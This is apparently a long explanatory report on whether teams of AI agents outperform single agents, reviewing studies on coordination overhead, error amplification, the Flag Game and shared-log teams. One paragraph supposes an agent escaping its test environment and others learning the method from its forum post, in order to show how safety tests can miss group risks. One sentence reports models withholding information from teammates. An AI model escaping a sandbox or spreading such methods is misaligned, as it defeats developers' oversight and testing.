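Some steps have to wait for others. The doctor's group, for example, cannot choose its search terms before somebody has understood the question, or combine its lists before the searches finish. If 5% of the work is sequential in this way, ten agents are 6.9 times as fast as one, and a hundred are 16.8 times as fast. Ten thousand agents fall just short of 20 times, which is the limit for any number of agents. In the robot task, six agents were twice as fast as one. The law predicts that speed-up if 40% of the task is sequential, but interference between the agents could also explain it.

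Amdahl's law caps the speedup for a task of fixed size. A larger group may take on a larger task, such as covering every trial of every vitamin, where a smaller share of the work has to be done in sequence. The law also leaves out the work of coordination, which tends to grow with the group.

A group of *n* agents has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible channels between pairs. Three agents have 3 channels, 100 have 4,950, and 10,000 have almost 50 million. An orchestrator reduces the number to one per worker, but it can become a bottleneck. A forum also gives each agent a single channel, but the agents still have to read it. If 10,000 agents each post 200 tokens, one round of posts comes to 2 million tokens, ten times what fits in a 200,000-token context window. In a group of that size, most agents therefore have to ignore most of what the others write.

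How much effort coordination takes depends on how tightly the parts of the job connect. Anthropic notes that coordination becomes much harder when agents depend on one another, and that large software projects develop dependencies that change as the work proceeds. A division of work that made sense at the start may therefore stop working well.

Tom's Hardware's *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to ‘build a thriving civilization’* describes a colony of 50 agents that had three hours to create a civilisation in the building game Minecraft. Four of them spent 11 minutes appointing a "sole fertilizer operator" to apply one piece of bone meal to one block of wheat. The colony survived but did not thrive, and bureaucracy was only part of the reason. Zombies killed a large number of the agents on the first night, after which the agents abandoned many of their ambitious plans.

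Economists often combine all such losses in the exponent λ. This is convenient for forecasts, but it doesn't show whether a group is waiting for a sequential step, repeating work or holding unproductive meetings, and each of these problems has a different remedy.

### Knowledge that accumulates

The most ambitious argument concerns what a group could build up over time. In a Latent Space interview, Noam Brown compared present models to cavemen who have yet to build a civilisation. He also described them as geniuses on their first day at work, who spend ten minutes on a task and then another ten when a user asks for something similar.

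Suppose a problem takes ten discoveries, each building on the last, and an agent makes three before its context window fills up and it has to start over. A thousand isolated agents would all stop at three. If each agent instead left its discoveries in a shared file for the next, the fourth agent would solve the problem.

That is a capability gain over agents that forget, but a single agent that kept good notes would achieve it too. The gain in this example depends on the archive, while a group adds speed and perhaps a wider choice of discoveries to build on. How an AI civilisation would store what it learned therefore matters a great deal. Brown's interviewer asked whether the agents would save skills in a library or whether developers would retrain the models on the new knowledge, and Brown declined to say.

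Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new forms of social organisation rather than from better individual brains. Primate intelligence grew with the size of the group, they write, and language let people inherit knowledge without rediscovering it. Writing, law and bureaucracy then let institutions coordinate for longer than a human life. Their example is a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding what the accounting system did for the economy. They expect the next leap to come from societies of people and AI agents, and they want researchers to design institutions for agents as carefully as they design the agents.

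They also claim that a society of sorts already exists inside a single model. According to their account of an earlier study by Evans, Agüera y Arcas and others, reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B improve by writing out exchanges between different points of view, which question and check one another, and not merely by thinking for longer. The researchers deliberately strengthened this conversational style and concluded that it was a cause of the models' better accuracy on hard problems. Models also develop more of this style when they are rewarded only for correct answers.

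If that is right, debate may improve reasoning, but other agents are less necessary because one model can hold the debate by itself. Evans and colleagues answer that today's models produce only one conversation, like the transcript of a town hall meeting, whereas effective human groups have hierarchies, specialists and several discussions at once. They add that AI developers have used almost none of a century's research on human teams. They do not compare a society of agents with one agent on the same budget, so their essay is better read as a reason to run such experiments than as a prediction of the results.

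Shalizi and Farrell, in *AI agents are self-enacting storybooks of human culture*, start from similar premises but reach a more cautious conclusion. They borrow the historian Jacques Barzun's distinction between intellect, which is knowledge fixed in writing, and the human intelligence that produces it. In their view, language models recombine this written knowledge, much as Homeric singers made every performance new by recombining familiar characters and episodes. Recombination can produce new ideas, as it does when a mathematician joins insights from distant fields. But civilisations also gain knowledge by testing ideas against the world, and agents would need ways to do this before Brown's comparison could hold.

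### Whether copies can teach each other anything

The most serious objection to the civilisation argument is that people in a civilisation know different things, while most agents in a large group are copies of one model and learned the same things in training. A group of identical experts in vitamin D, for example, has no expert in statistics to consult. This is also the most serious objection to debate among copies.

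The objection is decisive for some questions. Brown has pointed out that a model without web access either can recall a person's date of birth or can't, and that longer thinking will at best improve the guess. Asking a thousand copies would be no better. Puzzles that contain all the necessary information are a middle case. Copies generate some of their words at random, so they may produce different ideas, but they still share the same blind spots.

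The objection is much weaker once the agents start to work. An agent that has read 15 papers knows things that a copy with 15 other papers does not. In the city council study, giving one model different inputs was enough to make its errors partly different. Running experiments creates larger differences. If ten copies each spend an hour on a different approach and nine fail, a single post from each can keep the others from spending hours on the approaches that failed. Epoch AI likewise argues that communication helps because agents can try several approaches and tell each other which look promising.

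Agents can also become different through practice. The Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds* describes an experiment with societies of 10 to 17 agents, in which prices indicated which agents had useful tools and each agent learned from prices when to act. On a set of mathematics problems, a group of specialised agents that all ran the same Llama 3.1 model scored 15.9% at first and 57% after a series of practice problems. A single agent using that model scored 51.9%.

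Before it had practised, the specialised group did far worse than the single agent, so dividing one model into roles hurt performance until the group learned how to use them. The group finished 5.1 points ahead, but how much of that lead came from working as a group depends on whether the single agent had the same chance to practise.

Experience doesn't remove every shared weakness. Copies that read the same misleading result are likely to draw the same wrong conclusion, and an agent may find a copy's reasoning persuasive because it would have reasoned the same way. The reply to the objection is therefore strongest for tasks in which agents can discover and check new facts, such as programming, experiments and literature searches, and much weaker for questions of judgement.

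### Why a gain could come suddenly

Most of these arguments suggest that adding agents brings smooth and diminishing returns, but some tasks require a minimum number of agents. If the answer requires four full context windows of material to be available at once, three agents fail and four may succeed. A tight deadline can also set a minimum. Whether many real tasks have such a minimum is an open question. For those that do, results from small groups would poorly predict how large groups perform.

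Gradual improvements in the underlying model could also produce sudden gains in what a group can do. In the voting table, as the accuracy of each of 101 independent voters rises from 45% to 55%, the majority's accuracy rises from 16% to 84%. Better cooperation could have a similar effect. Suppose a task requires 20 handovers, in each of which one agent passes on a result and another has to understand and use it correctly. If each handover succeeds 80% of the time, all 20 succeed about 1% of the time. At 90% the figure is 12%, at 95% it is 36%, and at 99% it is 82%. The group's success rate would rise more gradually if the agents could detect and repair failed handovers.

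Something similar happened with reasoning, according to Brown. He thinks extra thinking time would barely have helped GPT-2. His account of earlier models that ignored messages and carried on alone fits the same pattern, though he did not apply the idea to cooperation. Second Thoughts' *45 Thoughts About Agents* describes a comparable change in single coding agents. Its author found he could be productive without looking at the code once Claude Opus 4.5 was released. He calls threshold effects a huge source of unpredictability in AI's impact.

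A developer could anticipate such a change by measuring handovers directly, which tests of one agent at a time cannot do. Social Europe's *Nobody Will Pull The Trigger When Humanity Loses Control Of AI*, an opinion piece, criticizes the European Union's AI Act for concentrating on evaluating individual models, much as financial regulators once examined individual banks and neglected the system that connected them.

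The formula for independent attempts shows how a group could surprise its developer even if its members never changed. Suppose an agent finds a way out of its test environment in one run out of 1,000. A safety test of 100 separate runs has a 90% chance of missing it. If 1,200 agents each run once, there is a 70% chance that at least one finds it, and if they share a forum, the others can learn the method from that agent's post.

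## Controlled comparisons of one agent with a coordinated group

Early experiments on groups of language models mostly used debate. Du and colleagues reported in 2023 that debate made models more accurate on mathematics and factual questions. Later that year, Smit and colleagues found that debate did not reliably beat self-consistency, a method in which one model answers a question several times and the software keeps the most common answer. Kim and colleagues, who review both studies, conclude that the benefit depends heavily on the task and the setup of the debate.

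Three agents that each write an answer and revise it twice produce nine answers in total. A budget-matched comparison would compare them with a vote among nine answers from a model working alone. *Flag Game* (Pavlova and Tanaka, 2026) cites several later studies in which discussion led agents to abandon correct answers or did no better than a simple vote.

Most of this research used exam-style questions, which a model can answer in a single response. Kim and colleagues argue that such questions suit groups unusually well, because a vote cancels out individual mistakes. Voting helps less when an agent works through many steps, because an early mistake affects the steps that follow.

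### The same tasks under five structures

In *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) compared one agent with four kinds of group on multi-step tasks that require tools. They varied only the model and how the agents worked together, keeping the prompts, tools and nominal budget the same.

The groups are three independent agents, three agents that debate for three rounds, an orchestrator that directs three workers for up to five rounds, and a hybrid in which the workers can also message each other.

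The December 2025 preprint covered nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on four tests, in 180 combinations of model, structure and test. The version in *Nature Machine Intelligence* adds two tests of programming and command-line work, bringing the total to 260 combinations. In the table, the percentages for groups are changes relative to the single agent's success rate, averaged over the models.

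| Test | Task | One agent succeeds | Best group | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Research for a financial analyst | 34.9% | Orchestrator, +81% | Independent, +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding facts across many web pages | 31.8% | Debate, +9% | Independent, −35% |
| WorkBench | Office work such as email and scheduling | 62.9% | Debate, +6% | Independent, −11% |
| Terminal-Bench | Work at the command line | 34.4% | Independent, +2% | Orchestrator, −19% |
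| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing reported problems in real software | 52.2% | Hybrid, −2% | Independent, −15% |
| PlanCraft | Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | Hybrid, −39% | Independent, −70% |

The average change across all tests and groups was −0.3%, but results varied widely between tasks. On the finance test, the orchestrator raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%. One worker could read regulatory news while another searched company filings and a third looked into operations. A single agent went through the same kinds of sources one at a time and covered them less thoroughly.

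PlanCraft tasks contain little work to divide among agents. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves six blocks of diorite into the crafting grid and crafts the wall. The orchestrated group assigned looking up the recipe to one agent, checking the inventory to a second and crafting to a third. But looking up the recipe took no time, and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third agent had useful work to do.

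Even on the finance test, much of the gain did not depend on communication. Independent agents, which never exchanged a message, scored 57% higher than the single agent, about 70% of the orchestrator's improvement. The scoring may explain some of that gain, because it uses experts' checklists, and three reports joined together are likely to cover more of a checklist than one.

*MoCo* (2026), a toolkit for combining language models, reports more favourable results overall. On 25 datasets, most of its methods beat models without collaboration in 61.0% of settings on average, and the best methods did so by up to 25.8%. However, the 61.0% figure doesn't measure the size of the typical gain or the resources needed to achieve it.

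### What the extra agents cost

Kim and colleagues measure overhead as the additional turns a group takes, where a turn is one exchange of reasoning and response:

overhead = (group's turns − single agent's turns) / single agent's turns

A single agent took 7.2 turns on average and an orchestrated group took 27.7, an overhead of 285%. The overhead was 263% for debate, 515% for the hybrid and 58% for independent work. The additional turns often brought no improvement. Over the first four tests, the orchestrated groups succeeded 46.3% of the time and the single agents 46.6%.

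These figures also cast doubt on how well the study matched the budgets. Kim and colleagues report that every system had the same total number of reasoning tokens and the same maximum number of steps. But their settings allow a single agent 10 steps, while three workers, each allowed three steps in each of five rounds, can take 45. The single agent and the orchestrated group had almost equal success rates, but the single agent achieved about three times as many successes per 1,000 tokens, so the group must have used about three times as many tokens.

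If the groups did have more resources, their losses on PlanCraft are even more striking, and their gain on the finance test is weaker evidence that coordination helps.

The study's most dramatic figure is easy to misread. In a summary of the preprint from January 2026, Kim and colleagues write that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, while an orchestrator limited this to 4.4 times. These numbers are estimates, based on the records of the runs, of how much extra work coordination failures caused. They do not compare how often groups and single agents fail. For that, the paper has a second measure:

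error amplification for tasks = (1 − group's success rate) / (1 − single agent's success rate)

Independent groups succeeded 37.0% of the time on average, so they failed 63.0% of the time, compared with 53.4% for single agents. The groups therefore failed about 1.18 times as often, which is a real disadvantage but far less than 17 times as often.

### The 45% threshold

The study's best-known claim is that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of the tasks. The reasoning is that a strong agent leaves few failures for the others to fix, while the overhead of coordination stays the same.

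Kim and colleagues derived the number from a regression, a formula fitted to the results of all 260 combinations. In this formula, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236 × *P*

where *P* is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations above the average. The expression reaches zero at *P* = 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%. Above that point it is negative, so the formula predicts that more agents make the result worse.

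The software test shows this pattern. GPT-5 nano, a small model, fixed one of 20 problems alone and seven with an orchestrator, while Claude Sonnet 4 fixed 14 alone but only ten with an orchestrator. On the two tests added in the journal version, the threshold correctly predicted the effect of coordination in 15 of 16 cases.

The exact number may be unreliable because each test had 20 problems, which gives each success rate a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. Chance would also produce part of this pattern, because a model that scores unusually high in one run will tend to score lower in the next, with or without other agents.

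The pattern also has exceptions. Debate slightly improved results on WorkBench, even though single agents scored well above 45% there. On Terminal-Bench, where single agents scored below 45%, the orchestrator made the average result considerably worse.

The statistical evidence is also weaker than the number of combinations suggests. Results from the same test resemble one another, so 260 combinations on six tests contain much less independent evidence than 260 separate experiments. When Kim and colleagues allowed for this, the term that produces the threshold was no longer statistically significant (*p* = 0.105). A related term remained significant (*p* = 0.004), and they treat it as confirmation of the threshold. But that term shows only that groups do better on tasks where single agents also do better, which one would expect even without a threshold.

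The journal version makes more modest claims than the preprint. Kim and colleagues first presented "quantitative scaling principles", but they now describe the threshold as a practical rule for choosing a structure. In the preprint, the formula explained 51% of the variation in results it had not been fitted to. With the two added tests, this fell to 37%, or 41% with a different measure of the models' ability. A simpler formula that used only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explained 36%, so the detailed measures of coordination added very little.

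The preprint also emphasised that coordination harms performance most on tasks with many tools. The larger dataset shows the same tendency, but it is not statistically significant after accounting for the similarity of results within a test.

The formula was better at choosing a structure than at predicting a score. It picked the best of the five structures for 87% of the combinations held back for checking, compared with 20% for a random choice. It was less accurate for newer models. On the web research test, it wrongly predicted that the hybrid would do best for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash.

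Groups still helped those newer models. Gemini 3 Pro scored 36% alone and 50% in a debate, and Gemini 3 Flash went from 34% to 48% with an orchestrator. GPT-5.2 improved less, from 45% to 48%. These results fit the idea that weaker agents gain more from working in a group, even though the formula's choice of group was wrong.

### Mistakes that arise between agents

Cemri and colleagues (2025) catalogued 14 ways multi-agent systems fail and grouped them into three broad categories. People who classified the failures agreed closely, scoring 0.88 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The doctor's search for vitamin D trials could suffer from failures in any of the three categories.

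A specification failure would occur if agent A never told B and C to look for trials in people over seventy. If C noticed that two papers described the same trial but didn't tell the others, the agents would be misaligned with each other. If A accepted B's list without checking that the trials existed, that would be a verification failure. A catalogue like this helps engineers find faults, but it can't show that groups fail more often than single agents, which also misread instructions and skip checks.

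Kim and colleagues compared error rates and found that groups reduced some kinds of mistake but introduced others. Single agents overlooked something they had already established in about 16% to 25% of cases. An orchestrator, which reads every worker's report, cut this to 8.3%. Groups also misunderstood messages or assigned conflicting tasks, which a single agent cannot do. These failures affected 1.8% of cases with an orchestrator and 12.4% with the hybrid, where messages travelled by more routes.

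### When strong agents are held back

A group may fail to benefit from a strong member. Kim and colleagues tested 13 groups that mixed stronger and weaker models on web research. The mixed groups with an orchestrator scored 12.6 percentage points lower, on average, than groups that used only the stronger model. For example, a group of only GPT-5 agents scored 34%, while a group with GPT-5 as orchestrator and GPT-5 nano as the workers scored 19%. With the roles swapped, the group scored 21%.

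In debate, by contrast, groups of mixed models scored 2 points higher on average than groups of the stronger models alone. Two copies of GPT-5 and one of GPT-5 nano reached 56%, compared with 50% for three copies of GPT-5, though a difference of six tasks in 100 could easily be luck. Weak agents probably do less harm in a debate because every agent works on the whole question, so a strong agent can find the answer even if a weak one doesn't. An orchestrator instead divides the question among its workers and depends on each of them to do its part.

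Agents can also fail to pass on what they know. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, describes an experiment with eight models. The agents were told to maximise the group's revenue and lost nothing by helping one another. More capable models did not cooperate more. OpenAI's o3 achieved only 17% of the best possible result.

An overall score would not show whether agents were unable or unwilling to cooperate, so the researchers automated one side of their communication to find out. Several capable models withheld information, although they gained nothing by it. Small rewards for sharing helped these models, while explicit rules for communicating roughly doubled the performance of models that lacked the skill to cooperate.

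### The Flag Game

Psychologists have found that human groups often neglect information that only one member holds. Pavlova and Tanaka, of NTT Research and Harvard, designed a game to study a similar problem in groups of agents. Each agent sees a small piece of a hidden national flag and guesses the country. Some pieces fit only one flag, while a plain red patch fits many.

The agents then exchange messages. In the main version, the software repeatedly picks one agent to speak and another to listen, and the listener remembers the last eight messages it received. Because the researchers know the right answer and decide what every agent sees, they can tell whether a group lacked the evidence or had it and ignored it.

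*Can Adding More AI Agents Reduce Performance?*, Shaw's account from NTT Research, describes groups of 4 to 128 agents. With GPT-4o in every role, the average share of agents that ended with the right country rose as groups grew to 16 agents and fell in larger groups. Shaw adds that the peak at 16 is specific to this task, model and way of communicating.

Small groups were more likely to fail by reaching a wrong consensus, and large groups by polarising. Pavlova and Tanaka define a wrong consensus as at least 85% of the agents choosing the same wrong country, and polarisation as no country reaching 85% and at least two holding 25% each. In one run with the French flag, a group of four had too little evidence, a group of 16 agreed on France, and a group of 64 split between France and Peru, whose flag also has red and white stripes.

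Their explanation starts from the evidence that a group is likely to contain. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10% of the pieces convince an agent that the flag is French and 4% convince it that the flag is Peruvian. For each kind of piece, the formula for independent attempts gives the chance that at least one agent in a group receives it.

| Agents | At least one is convinced of France | At least one is convinced of Peru |
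|---|---|---|
| 4 | 34% | 15% |
| 16 | 81% | 48% |
| 64 | 99.9% | 93% |

In most groups of four, nobody has decisive evidence for France. The agents copy one another's guesses until they agree, and they may agree on the wrong country. In a group of 16, somebody probably recognises France, and about half the time nobody is convinced of Peru, so the right answer can spread to everyone. A group of 64 almost always contains some agents convinced of France and others convinced of Peru. Neither side can convert the other, and both keep winning over undecided agents.

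If the undecided agents copy whatever they hear without favouring either country, the share that believes in France settles at 10 / (10 + 4), or 71%. The other 29% believe in Peru, so the group is polarised.

This simple account does not fully explain the peak at 16. When agents copy without bias and evidence for the truth is more common, average accuracy keeps rising as the group grows. To reproduce the peak, Pavlova and Tanaka assume that undecided agents lean towards one answer, and use the mix of evidence from each actual run. Because they also chose some of the model's values to make its results resemble the observed pattern, the resemblance is only modest support for their explanation.

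The published peak is in the agents' average accuracy. If 71% of them choose France, a majority vote still gives the right answer even though the average is lower than in a unanimous group, so someone who used the vote might not notice a decline. Pavlova and Tanaka regard polarisation as less dangerous than a wrong consensus, because some agents still hold the correct belief and could help the group recover.

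### Following the crowd

Pavlova and Tanaka tested how readily an agent conforms by giving it a fixed piece of a flag and filling its memory with messages from other agents, some naming the right country and some a wrong one. They then raised the share of wrong messages. When the piece matched only one country, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 kept to the evidence, but Claude Haiku 4.5 abandoned the right answer as that share grew. When the piece was ambiguous, GPT-5.4 often considered other countries that matched it instead of copying the answer in the messages.

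Listening to other agents can help, but the best amount depends on how agents exchange messages. In a version where every agent saw all the current guesses, stronger instructions to take other agents into account raised average accuracy from 54% to 81%. When agents communicated in pairs, moderately strong instructions worked best and the strongest worked worst. An agent in a pair hears one opinion at a time, so a single mistaken speaker probably has more influence.

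A shared mistake also becomes harder to correct as a group grows. Pavlova and Tanaka gave one eighth of the agents in each group a new piece that reliably identified the flag. This raised accuracy by an average of 40% in groups of 8 but only about 17% in groups of 128.

Differences between the agents can make a group less likely to settle on a shared mistake. In groups of eight where everyone saw all the guesses, mixtures of GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 beat groups of either model alone. The two models were about equally accurate by themselves but made different errors. When GPT-4o was wrong, it usually named a country that fitted the piece it saw, while GPT-5.4 more often named one that did not.

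These models were closely matched on the task, unlike GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano in Kim and colleagues' mixed groups. Together, the results suggest that diversity helps when agents have similar ability but make different mistakes, and that adding a weaker model for variety can hurt performance more than the variety helps.

Kim and colleagues found that groups whose agents produced very similar outputs succeeded slightly less often, but similarity accounted for less than 2% of the variation in success (correlation −0.136). Successful runs also contained fewer contradictions than failed ones, so agents need to bring different information to a task and still agree on what that information means.

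In another version of the game, a manager reads the agents' reports and decides on the country without seeing any piece of the flag. With the same agents reporting, GPT-5.4 as manager was right 57% of the time and GPT-4o about 48%. In Kim and colleagues' web research task, however, the stronger model was usually more useful as a worker than as the orchestrator. The manager in the Flag Game only has to weigh conflicting reports, whereas web research can't succeed unless the workers find the facts.

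The Flag Game shows how groups pool scattered evidence. It does not show whether dividing the evidence was worthwhile, because it does not compare the group with a single agent that has the same information. An agent that saw all 16 pieces at once might well identify the flag without any discussion.

### Whether training would change the results

Nearly all these experiments used already released models without training them further for the tasks. Kim and colleagues also left the models unchanged, and they did not adapt the prompts to particular structures or models. Their main comparison used small groups, mostly with three workers, and its strongest models were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) raises the question of whether the usual training produces agents that can collaborate flexibly. Poor results with such models may reflect a lack of training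 in collaboration more than a limit on what groups can do.

Some of the failures look correctable. Changing the instructions raised accuracy by 27 percentage points in one version of the Flag Game, and small incentives led agents to share information they had withheld. Training that rewards the whole group's result, as Moonshot AI does for its orchestrator, could plausibly have similar effects. It could also teach an orchestrator to leave a short task like crafting a wall to one agent. But it could not create parallel work in a task that has none, and it would not remove the blind spots that copies of one model share.

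Results from newer systems suggest that 45% is not a fixed limit. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 on BrowseComp and OpenAI's GPT‑5.6 Sol on Terminal-Bench 2.1 each scored well above 45% as a single agent, and both scored higher when run as a group.

Neither case refutes Kim and colleagues' findings, because the groups could use more computation. A direct test would run a model trained to cooperate both alone and in a group, on the same total budget, and would include tasks that the model already solves more than half the time. Ideally, it would also test a version of the model without the cooperative training, to show whether any difference came from that training or from a generally better model.

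## What happens to results as teams grow on long tasks

The experiments in the previous section mostly used about three agents on tasks of a few dozen steps. Many real groups are larger and run for hours or days, so developers need to know how results change with the number of agents and the time they have.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, as summarised by Understanding AI, reports how results changed as teams grew. The largest improvement came from moving from one agent to ten, and adding more agents helped much less. With two hours to work, 100 agents far outperformed groups of 10 and 30, but the smaller groups caught up when they had more time.

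This is mostly a gain in speed, and it may take extra computation. A hundred agents use 200 agent-hours in two hours, while ten agents take twenty hours to use as many. If the ten agents match the larger group's two-hour result in less than twenty hours, the larger group has used more computation to reach the same result sooner.

Ramez Naam, a futurist who doubts that AI will soon improve itself explosively, thinks this pattern is general. He argues that more agents solve many problems sooner but help much less with harder ones. He reads the best data on large teams as showing logarithmic or weaker returns. With logarithmic returns, going from 100 agents to 1,000 helps only as much as going from 10 to 100. He also says he would like more experimental data.

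### A game that only the team finished

The best evidence that groups do more than save time comes from Park and colleagues, whose flat teams share a log and a record of scores. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3. An agent gets no instructions and has to work out the rules, the goal and the controls by playing. Each game has six to ten levels, each with a limit on moves. For every game, the researchers ran 64 solo attempts, 20 attempts by teams of three and 20 by teams of five. They chose an older model because newer ones, such as GPT-6 Astra, solve these games easily and would leave little for a team to add.

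Teams of three communicating agents finished 4.6% of games, compared with 1.4% for the best of three independent agents. Teams of five finished 8.0%, compared with 2.2% for the best of five. It would take about 13 independent agents to match a team of three and about 33 to match a team of five, so the advantage of communicating was still growing at a team size of five.

Most of the gain came from very few games. Teams of five finished only four of the 25 games even once, and two games, FT09 and LP85, account for more than four fifths of their total.

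Lone agents never finished the game LP85, while teams of five usually did. A team of five also gets five times as many moves, so Park and colleagues gave a single agent five times the usual number. It cleared no level in more than 10% of its attempts. When five agents played independently, at least one cleared the first level 72% of the time, but none cleared the fourth. On a second game, SB26, the team finished 15% of the time, the best of five independent agents finished about 8% of the time, and the single agent with extra moves never finished.

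LP85 therefore meets the definition of a capability gain for this model and these budgets. But Park and colleagues ran the extra tests on two games where they already knew communication helped, so the results don't show how common such gains are.

The advantage disappeared when five agents shared one agent's normal budget. On LP85 they did not get past the first level, and on both games they did worse than a single agent with the same total budget. Each agent apparently needs enough moves to discover something worth sharing. Across all the games, independent agents led until each had written about 400,000 tokens. After that, they needed more than twice as many tokens as a team to reach the same success rate.

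### Why sharing progress can matter so much

Park and colleagues explain the gain with a simple model of a task that consists of several steps. An agent working alone has to get through every step by itself. In a team, whoever finishes a step first posts the result, and everyone continues from there. Suppose two agents would take these times (the numbers are invented):

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
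|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A alone | 1 hour | 9 hours | 2 hours | 12 hours |
| Agent B alone | 8 hours | 2 hours | 3 hours | 13 hours |
| A and B sharing results | 1 hour | 2 hours | 2 hours | 5 hours |

If *X*ᵢⱼ is the time that agent *i* needs for step *j*, the two completion times are

*T*(independent) = minᵢ Σⱼ *X*ᵢⱼ

*T*(team) = Σⱼ minᵢ *X*ᵢⱼ

When the agents work independently, the result is the fastest agent's total time. The team's total is the sum of the fastest times for each step. In this model the team is never slower, and its advantage grows with the number of steps.

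A deadline makes the difference much larger. Suppose a task has 20 steps that each take an agent an hour on average, and an agent's chance of finishing a step in the next minute doesn't depend on how long it has already tried. With ten hours available, a lone agent finishes the task about 0.3% of the time, and the best of five independent agents finishes 1.7% of the time. A team of five almost always finishes, taking four hours on average.

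Yet with 30 hours, the lone agent would finish 98% of the time. The team in this model is five times as fast, but it can't do anything that one agent couldn't do with more time. It also doesn't use more total agent time, since five agents working for four hours and one working for twenty both use 20 agent-hours.

So the model alone cannot explain LP85, where extra moves barely helped a single agent. Lone agents probably also stall, perhaps because they settle on a mistaken idea of the rules and have no other agent's findings to correct it.

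The model also assumes that agents keep searching in different directions after they share a result. If five agents pursue only two different ideas, they progress only as fast as two agents would. Park and colleagues tried to prevent this by instructing each agent to adopt a teammate's approach only after seeing a clearly better result, and then to keep at least one variation of its own.

### Research problems that take days

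Games with levels suit this kind of sharing unusually well, so Park and colleagues also tried two open-ended problems. One was to write a program that packs irregular shapes made of squares into the smallest possible rectangle. The score was the average share of the rectangle that the shapes filled across 70 cases.

Sixty agents worked alone and another 60 worked in teams of three, each for three hours. The best solo run scored 0.883 and the best team 0.945. In the winning team, one agent thought of placing each shape where it touches as many filled squares as possible, but its program was slow and the score barely changed for half an hour. A second agent rebuilt the method from the description in the log, without reading the code, and made it fast enough to try every orientation of every shape, which raised the score past 0.90. A third agent then counted the walls of the rectangle as contact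 too. The strongest solo agent also tried placing shapes by contact but could not make it work as well in three hours.

More time did not close the gap between solo agents and teams. With up to 72 hours, the best of 12 solo runs scored 0.893 with Claude Opus 4.6, against 0.922 for the better of two teams of four. With Sonnet 4.6, the scores were 0.891 and 0.910. The teams used eight agents in total for each model, compared with twelve for the solo runs. These comparisons all depend on the best run in each group, so luck plays a part, but the teams scored higher with both models.

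The other problem was to make the smallest program that recognises handwritten digits with at least 99.4% accuracy. GPT‑5.6 Sol agents had 96 hours. The best of four independent agents got down to 3,160 bytes, and a team of four reached 1,957. The team was behind for about the first hour. Then one agent found a compact design of 5,329 bytes, the other three adopted it within ten minutes, and each began to shrink a different part. Near the end, an agent whose version had fallen behind combined it with a teammate's final layer and took the lead again.

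The team also beat what Park and colleagues call the best-known human solution, at 2,461 bytes. The researchers obtained that figure by compressing an existing open-source model themselves, so this comparison is less informative than the one with independent agents.

In *CORAL*, Qu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built a similar system in which agents share past attempts, notes and reusable tools. The software also reminds agents to record what they learned and to change direction if they get stuck. They tested it on a programming task set by Anthropic, in which the aim is to make a program finish in as few processor cycles as possible. One agent got the program down to 1,350 cycles, and four agents got it down to 1,103.

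The four agents tested 596 versions of the program, though, compared with 56 for the single agent. Both runs continued until they stopped improving, but the difference in the number of tests means that four agents working independently might have closed some of the gap. Qu and colleagues also found a 5.0% improvement from four agents on the packing problem.

### Ten teams of ten

A developer with 100 agents can split them into ten teams of ten, a compromise between one large team and 100 separate attempts. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this arrangement in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*. The teams work independently, and a verifier picks the best result.

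The researchers mainly used Qwen3.8-27B, a model small enough to run on their own processors. The 12 tasks include finding the source of groundwater pollution from measurements at wells, filling gaps in a mathematical proof written in Lean, designing a stiff structure from limited material, and speeding up programs for graphics processors. Agents had 12 hours for each task except one in computer security, which lasted six. Each agent worked in its own copy of the environment.

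The teams had no hierarchy. Members received a note about a shared forum and were asked to post clear successes and failures there, with the exact change and score, but they were free to ignore it. A team's score was the best result any member achieved. The whole study used more than 8,000 agent runs and about 95,000 agent-hours.

With 100 agents in total, the best of ten teams beat the best of 100 independent agents on 10 of the 12 tasks. The average gain across all 12 was 27%, but much of that came from the Lean proof, where the teams filled 54.8% of the gaps and the independent agents filled 19.0%, a gain of 188%. The average gain across the other 11 tasks was about 12%.

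Teams had a smaller advantage over independent agents when there were fewer agents. A single team of ten scored 10% higher on average than the best of ten independent agents, or about 3% higher without the Lean task. Fifty independent agents achieved 81% to 100% of the improvement that 100 did, so adding more agents beyond 50 brought little further gain.

Wang and colleagues also tried one team of 100 agents on four tasks. Ten teams of ten beat it on all four, by 8% to 30%. On two of the tasks, the large team did worse than the best of 100 agents that never communicated. As single teams grew, their results rose at first but fell between 64 and 100 agents on every task.

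The best arrangement was somewhere between the extremes, though not always in the same place. Here are the results for two tasks, one that asks for a program to classify the points in a network and another, KDA Chunk Forward, that asks for a fast program for graphics processors:

| How 100 agents work | Network task (0 to 100) | Graphics task (runs per millisecond) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 independent agents | 81.5 | 11.8 |
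| 20 teams of 5 | 77.6 | 13.9 |
| 10 teams of 10 | 95.1 | 16.5 |
| 2 teams of 50 | 100.0 | 14.5 |

With 20 to 50 agents available, teams of three to five did best on the pollution and Lean tasks, and teams of ten did best on the network task. Ten is therefore a reasonable team size to start with, though not necessarily the best one for a given task.

Large teams may fail because their members copy one another too quickly. In one team of nine working on the pollution task, six of the other eight agents submitted a teammate's new solution within ten minutes. Such copying does less harm in a small team because other teams are still exploring other solutions, but a team of 100 has no other teams to do this.

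The forum is another possible explanation for the decline. In the largest teams it held thousands of posts, so for teams of 64 and 100 the index showed only the newest 100 titles and any unread posts. Teams of up to ten could see everything. A better way to search old posts might reduce the decline.

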